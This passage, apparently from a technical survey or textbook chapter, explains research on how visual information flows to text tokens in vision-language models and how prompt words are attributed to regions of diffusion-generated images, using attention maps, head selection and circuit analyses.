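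To trace the route of information, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, used videos that each had two Italian descriptions, one subtly wrong. They blocked attention from parts of the text to the video in every layer, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two descriptions when each was placed in the response. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in percentage points, for descriptions that differ in a spatial, temporal or causal detail.

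| Text that can't read the video | Spatial | Temporal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −6.5 | −7.9 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −5.1 | −15.5 |
| Response | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

Removing the video altogether lowered accuracy by about 13 points on spatial details and 19 on causal ones, so most of the video's benefit passes through the two options. Blocking the response had almost no effect, even though the response contained the description being scored. These results confirm the indirect route and show that it runs through the words that distinguish the possible answers. The instruction, "Choose the correct description", doesn't mention anything in the video and receives little information from it, much like the question in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

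The temporal results are less informative, because accuracy was only 43 percent with the video available. The wording seems partly responsible, since Qwen preferred the correct description only 13 percent of the time when that description contained the Italian for "while".

Testa and colleagues also report that the effects appear in middle and late layers, later than Zhang and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible because Testa and colleagues blocked every layer at once, then used a logit lens to measure the model's preference at each layer. Their curves show the layer at which the loss of information appears in the vocabulary predictions, which can be many layers after the information would have reached the text tokens.

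Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimate where information about the answer is located at each layer. They average the vectors at the image positions and at the question positions separately, then estimate how much information about the answer each average contains that the other doesn't. In the last layer of two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, about 82 percent of the information was available only from the question positions and about 6 percent only from the image positions. By that layer, the question positions already contain information from the image, so these figures don't mean that the models mostly ignore the image. When the researchers blocked attention from the question positions to the image positions, the amount available only from the image positions increased, as one would expect if the visual evidence had stayed there. The estimates depend on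 heavily compressed vectors and a Gaussian approximation, and Wu and colleagues treat them as a proxy, so the direction of such a shift is more reliable than its size.

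## Tracing prompt words into generated images

In Stable Diffusion and PixArt, image positions attend to the prompt, so word $j$ adds the contribution vector $\alpha_{ij}^h u_j^h$ to image position $i$ through head $h$. The text encoder processes the prompt once, before generation starts, so the output-projected value $u_j^h$ stays the same at every denoising step and only the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}^h$ change.

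### Choosing a target

A generated image has no single number comparable to the logit of a language model's answer. At each step, the network predicts the noise at every image position, and a sampler uses this prediction to remove a little of the noise before the next step.

The simplest target is the output of the cross-attention layers. It gives a map of the positions that attend to a word, but doesn't show how the word affects the finished picture. To get closer to the picture, an analyst can choose a number computed from one step's noise prediction and take the inner product of each contribution vector with that number's gradient. A third target is a property of the finished picture, such as whether a program finds a square above a circle. This target suits interventions because it needs no gradient.

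In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) rejected gradients and perturbations as ways to trace prompt words in Stable Diffusion. Gradients would need a backward pass through all the steps for every pixel, and in pilot experiments even small perturbations produced a very different image. The objection to gradients applies to maps that score every pixel separately. If the target is one number, such as a classifier's score for "dog", one backward pass is enough, although it still has to run through every step. The problem with perturbations is harder to avoid, because a region of the original image may have no counterpart in the new one. Experimenters therefore usually score properties such as layout and average the scores over many images.

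Most generators also use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}) .$$

If the prediction at one position is 0.3 with the prompt and 0.1 with an empty prompt, and the guidance scale $g$ is 4.5, the sampler uses 0.1 + 4.5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The pass with the prompt contributes 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.35, and the other pass subtracts 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. An empty prompt still contains tokens, such as the marker that ends the text. If that marker changed the prediction equally in both passes, its effect would be added to the result once, while the effect of "dog" would be multiplied by 4.5. Averaging the attention maps of the two passes would mix the map for a word with the map for whatever fills the same slot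 in the empty prompt, so the maps are better recorded separately.

Later steps also depend on earlier ones. A word's contribution in the first step changes the picture, which changes the queries in the second step and therefore the attention weights of every word. Adding up a word's contributions over all steps gives the correct total of what the layers wrote from that word, but it leaves out how early contributions affected later ones.

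### DAAM

Tang and colleagues instead added up attention weights, in a method they called diffusion attentive attribution maps, or DAAM. Stable Diffusion's network, a U-Net, works at several resolutions, so its layers produce attention maps of different sizes. DAAM enlarges each map to the size of the final image and sums over steps $t$, layers $l$ and heads $h$:

$$D_j(x) = \sum_{t,l,h} \tilde\alpha_j^{\,t,l,h}(x) ,$$

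where $\tilde\alpha_j^{\,t,l,h}(x)$ is the enlarged map for word $j$ at pixel $x$. To turn the result into an outline, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach a fixed fraction of the map's maximum.

The researchers tested the outlines on 100 images generated from ordinary photo captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0. They outlined by hand every object named by a countable noun in the prompt, and measured the overlap as intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. With a threshold of 0.4, DAAM averaged 60.7 percent over all nouns. STEGO, a segmentation model trained without labelled outlines, scored 53.6, and CLIPSeg, trained on labelled outlines, scored 71.6. DAAM had an advantage over STEGO because it used the prompt. On another 100 images whose captions had randomly swapped nouns, DAAM's score fell only slightly, to 58.3.

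Many words don't name things with a visible outline, so Tang and colleagues had people rate the maps. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three raters judged how well the highlighted area in each map reflected the word. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored around "good", while numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". These results exclude words that any rater found too abstract, such as "the".

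Both tests measure whether a map looks right, not whether the word caused what appears there. The paper comes closer to a causal test with descriptive adjectives, whose maps spread far beyond the nouns they modified. When the researchers kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed, so the spread seems to reflect a real effect of the adjective.

DAAM leaves out values and output projections, but this does less harm than in the image-to-text direction. Within one head, the length of a word's contribution is $\alpha_{ij}^h \lVert u_j^h \rVert$, and the second factor is the same at every image position. The attention map and the norm map therefore have exactly the same shape. They differ once the method adds heads together, because DAAM counts a head that writes a long vector no more than one that writes almost nothing. Suppose the output-projected value of "dog"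 has a length of 3 in one head and 0.1 in another:

| Quantity for the word "dog" | Dog's region | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in head 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight in head 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum of weights | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sum of contribution lengths | 1.82 | 0.36 |

The summed weights barely separate the dog from the background, although nearly everything that "dog" adds goes to the dog's region.

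A cross-attention map also doesn't show the information that later passes between image positions. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises studies of U-Nets reporting that cross-attention layers bring in the prompt's content, while self-attention layers relate more to spatial layout.

### Matching heads to visual concepts

If heads differ in what they contribute, a map could use only the relevant ones. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find those heads. They chose 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and colours, and had a language model list ten words for each. They then generated 2,100 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads.

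At each of the 50 denoising steps, the researchers compared a head's queries, taken from the image in progress, with keys for 34 words, one sampled from each concept's list. A softmax over these words gave each image position a set of weights, which they averaged over the image. The concept with the highest average received one point for that head. Awarding a point instead of adding the weights prevents heads with extreme weights from dominating. After 105,000 of these comparisons per head, each concept had 128 totals, one per head, which they rescaled and called its head relevance vector.

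The 34 words needn't appear in the prompt, and the comparison uses only queries and keys. The vector therefore shows which concept a head's queries match best, but not what the head would output when it attends to the word.

To check this, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on the prompt's words by −2 in one head after another, leaving the start and end markers unchanged. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look was gone once they had altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had altered 71. CLIP similarity scores showed the same pattern for other concepts. The test takes account of values and output projections, because the altered weights multiply them. However, it is harsher than removing a head, because it changes each word's contribution by three times as much as deleting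 that contribution would. For example, a weight of 0.3 becomes −0.6 rather than 0.

Ambiguous words provide more practical evidence. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the plant when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues strengthened the ambiguous word's weights in heads relevant to the intended concept and weakened them in heads relevant to the unwanted one, which reduced the rate of misinterpretation from 63.0 to 15.9 percent. The heads must therefore differ in which sense of a word they pass on, because changing the word's weights across interchangeable heads would not favour one sense.

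Park, Ko and colleagues returned to word maps in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026). They averaged the maps of only the 30 heads most relevant to animals and compared the result with DAAM, which uses all 128. They tested both methods on 100 images of ten animals. The table shows the average overlap, in percent, with outlines from an automatic segmentation program.

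| Threshold | All heads (DAAM) | 20 most relevant | 30 most relevant | 40 most relevant | 30 least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 46.5 |

The 30 most relevant heads beat DAAM by 2 to 5 points, but 20 heads did worse than DAAM at every threshold. The researchers chose 30 using the same 100 images, so the gain might be smaller on new images. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger and is better evidence that the heads differ. The experiment covers one model and one concept.

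Selecting heads can also separate two meanings that DAAM merges. For a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map of "mouse" from the animal heads covered only the animal, and the map from the electronics heads covered only the device.

Selecting heads gives each a weight of 1 or 0, so it only partly makes up for leaving out the value lengths. Multiplying each head's map by the length of the word's output-projected value would take little extra computation, because the lengths don't change between steps. Adding the contribution vectors themselves would also let contributions from different heads cancel.

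### From the word "above" to a square's position

A map can show which image positions attend to a word, but not why they do. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) explained why for a small model with separate cross-attention layers in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained PixArt-style generators from scratch on 10,000 drawings of two shapes, one red and one blue, with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". The largest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 64 image positions and space for 20 text tokens.

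In the first version, each word has a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption, so no word's vector contains information about another word. Without the position codes, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" have the same set of word vectors, and relation accuracy was about 21 percent, rather than 84 percent.

**Finding the heads.** The researchers generated 49 images for each of 96 captions, recorded every cross-attention map, and sorted the tokens at both ends by category. A program found the square, circle or triangle in each finished image, which gave a mask $M_i$ over the image positions. A second mask, $N_j$, marked the words of one kind, such as those for the relation. The score of a head in one layer and step was

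$$S = \sum_{i,j} M_i\, \alpha_{ij}\, N_j .$$

Averaging over the 14 steps left one number per head, which reduced more than ten million maps to tables small enough to inspect. Sorting by category kept the objects' different locations from blurring the average. The researchers scored the passes with the prompt separately from those without it.

Head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) dominated the attention from the image positions of the caption's first object to relation words. L4H3 linked each object's positions to the word for its shape, whether that word came first or second. L2H8 was already active at the first denoising step, when the picture was pure noise. The mask used to identify the object's positions came from the finished picture, so the head was attending from the places where the object would later appear. L4H3 was most active between steps 4 and 8, around the time the objects became visible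 in their final positions.

**Testing the queries and keys.** At the first step, the image positions contain mostly noise and a code for their place on the grid, so Wang and colleagues computed L2H8's queries from the place codes alone and its keys from the relation words alone. The scores formed a smooth slope across the grid. For "above", they were highest at the top. The map for "below and right" was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head's weights thus contain a rule for turning a relation word into a region of the image.

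This suggests a way to search for such heads without generating any images. For each head, the researchers compute the scores, subtract the mean from both the scores and an ideal slope in the correct direction, and measure the cosine between the two. On a grid with two rows and two columns, scores of 2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row would have a cosine of 1 with the slope for "above", while scores of 2 in the left column and 0 in the right would have a cosine of 0. The search only produces candidates, because it assumes that place codes dominate the queries and doesn't measure a head's output.

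The researchers then removed each head's input from one kind of word. Removing the relation words from L2H8 lowered relation accuracy from 67 to 33 percent, while doing the same to other heads had a negligible effect. The accuracy measure accepts "above and to the right" as "above", and roughly 30 percent of pictures would pass if the shapes were placed at random, so little of the model's ability to follow relation words seems to remain. Removing the object words from L4H3 lowered shape accuracy only from 90 to 76 percent. Other heads must therefore also supply the shapes, even though removing any one of them made little difference.

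To test whether the two heads work in sequence, Wang and colleagues added L2H8's value-output vector to the place codes and used the result as L4H3's image input. The positions marked by this vector then attended selectively to the word "square". Without the vector, L4H3 showed no clear attention pattern. The first head therefore tags part of the grid, and the second head's queries use that tag to determine which positions attend to the shape word.

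A sum of L4H3's contribution vectors would attribute nothing to the word "above", because the vector that L4H3 adds comes from "square". Instead, "above" influences L4H3's attention weights, just as an earlier head influences an induction head's attention so that it finds the right word. The injection test measures this link directly but skips everything between the two heads. It therefore shows that L4H3 can read the tag, but doesn't measure how much of the tag remains after the intervening layers in a normal run.

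The same kind of relation head appeared in two smaller models. The smallest model, with three layers, had no such head and placed the shapes correctly only about 5 percent of the time.

### Text encoders that mix the words

Wang and colleagues trained another model on the same task with T5, a pretrained text encoder whose self-attention blends information between words. The new model's relation accuracy was similar, at 81 percent, but the category search found no clear relation head.

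Masking one word at a time showed that the T5 encoder had already copied the relation between the two shapes into the vector for the second shape, and that the generator read both the shape and the relation from there. Hiding the relation words from the image had little effect. Hiding the word for the first shape reduced relation accuracy by 15 percent, and hiding the word for the second reduced shape, relation and binding accuracy (binding means giving each shape its own colour) by 50 percent. Hiding the end-of-sentence marker ruined the pictures. If the marker is an attention sink, this could be because the other words' attention weights grew to replace it.

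The researchers next split the vector for the second shape into a sum of parts for the shape, its colour, the first shape and the relation. The relation part explained about 12 percent of the variance in T5's output and 21 percent after the generator's learned projection. When they used this part to compute keys, they found a new head, L3H7, with the slope test. They then subtracted the part for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

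Context mixing moves information between tokens before a map is computed, so any map that credits a word can be calculated correctly and still have the wrong label. In the T5 model, the map for "above" shows where the image attends to the token at that position in the caption, but hiding that token hardly changes the picture. The map for "square" covers the layout as well as the shape.

Passing the scores back through the text encoder would help, but each word's share would need to be calculated separately for each head. L3H7 responds mainly to the relation part of the "square" vector, so "above" should get most of the credit in that head and little in a head that responds mainly to the shape part.

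Adding "the" before the second object lowered the T5 model's relation accuracy from 81 to 50 percent, but the model with random word vectors stayed at about 85 percent. The T5 model's accuracy fell because the extra word shifted the vector for the second shape along the relation directions. A third model, with CLIP's text encoder, also got the relation mainly from the second shape, but the added word affected it much less. Removing two of its heads together made the layout nearly random, while hiding the end-of-sentence marker slightly improved its results.

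The evidence is thinner for PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained by others on ordinary images. It was accurate enough to use on only 8 of 30 object pairs, partly because it tends to put certain objects on a particular side whatever the prompt says. Wang and colleagues masked each word of the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found most of the spatial information in the relation word, with some in the nouns. They describe this as consistent with their small models, but PixArt-Sigma also uses T5, and in their own T5 model the relation word barely mattered. The slope test found three candidate heads, but they did not test these heads by removing them. The search method can therefore be used on a pretrained model, but nobody has yet shown that such a model contains the same circuit.

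### Contributions and attention outputs in newer generators

Some recent work does include the values and output projections. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) score a prompt token by summing its contribution over heads, taking the norm, and averaging over image positions. They use the score to find the layers that introduce a particular character, artist or landmark into the picture in three generators, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX.

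They tested the selected layers by changing the prompt in those layers alone. For example, the selected layers would get "a character walking through a desert" while the rest of the model got "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, changing four layers removed about 80 percent of the artists' styles they tried. Picasso's style typically took six to eight layers and Van Gogh's about twelve. This is causal evidence that the layers the norm selects affect the generated image, but it doesn't test a map of image regions.

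The test was more complicated in FLUX because it uses joint attention, like Stable Diffusion 3. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) notes that in such models the text also attends to the image, so the text vectors change from layer to layer and absorb information from the picture. A word's output-projected value is no longer fixed between steps, and the position of "dog" may come to hold information about the grass. Zarei and colleagues had to run FLUX on both prompts and copy the text vectors from the neutral run into the selected layers of the other run.

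*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) uses the outputs of FLUX's attention layers to map where concepts appear in an image. It adds tokens for concepts such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", which attend to the image and to one another. The image and prompt tokens can't attend to the concept tokens, so they don't affect the picture. In each layer, the method takes the inner product of a concept's attention output $o_c$ with the attention output $o_x$ at each image position, and applies a softmax over the concepts. It then averages the maps over layers.

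They tested the maps on 4,276 real photographs with known outlines, adding noise so that FLUX could process them. A medium amount of noise worked best. The table shows the average overlap, in percent, between the known outlines and maps made from different quantities inside FLUX.

| Quantity compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys (attention maps) | 59.9 |
| Values | 29.7 |
| Attention outputs | 71.0 |

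DAAM scored 64.6 on the same photographs with Stable Diffusion XL and 47.6 with Stable Diffusion 2. On photographs with several kinds of object, attention outputs beat FLUX's attention maps by even more, scoring 51.4 against 27.0. These maps use queries from the text and keys from the image, so they show where the text attends to the image, the opposite of DAAM's direction.

Attention outputs clearly make better outlines, and *MMDiff* (2026) reuses them as spatial guidance for predicting properties of each part of an image. But these maps measure resemblance to a concept, not the flow of information from the prompt. A concept token contributes nothing to the picture, and the method can map "sky" even if the prompt never mentions it. A bright region shows that the model represents something like sky there, but identifying which prompt tokens put it there still requires their contribution vectors.

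Those tokens may not be words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, which uses joint attention and takes its text vectors from a chat language model. Every prompt therefore ends with the same five template tokens, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. For the prompt "An apple", the image positions gave 23 percent of their attention to the template tokens and 2 percent to the two words. Over 553 short prompts, the figures were 19 percent and 4.6 percent.

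Li and colleagues found that the template tokens come to hold the object's identity inside the generator. At the text encoder's output, these tokens look like ordinary attention sinks, since replacing their vectors there with an average over 100 prompts hardly changed the pictures (median similarity 0.99). Inside the generator, the image positions read the prompt's words in the first layer, the template tokens read the identity from the image in the second, and later layers read it back from the template tokens. A word map that covered all layers would miss most of this later information flow, because it passes through tokens unrelated to the word.

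Li and colleagues also conclude that the heads that attend most to the prompt's words have little effect. Removing a quarter of all heads, starting with those that attended most to the words, lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes. But they removed the heads only in the late denoising steps, when the objects are already in place, so this result is weak evidence about the early steps. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no chat template, so the same information would have to take a different route in those models.
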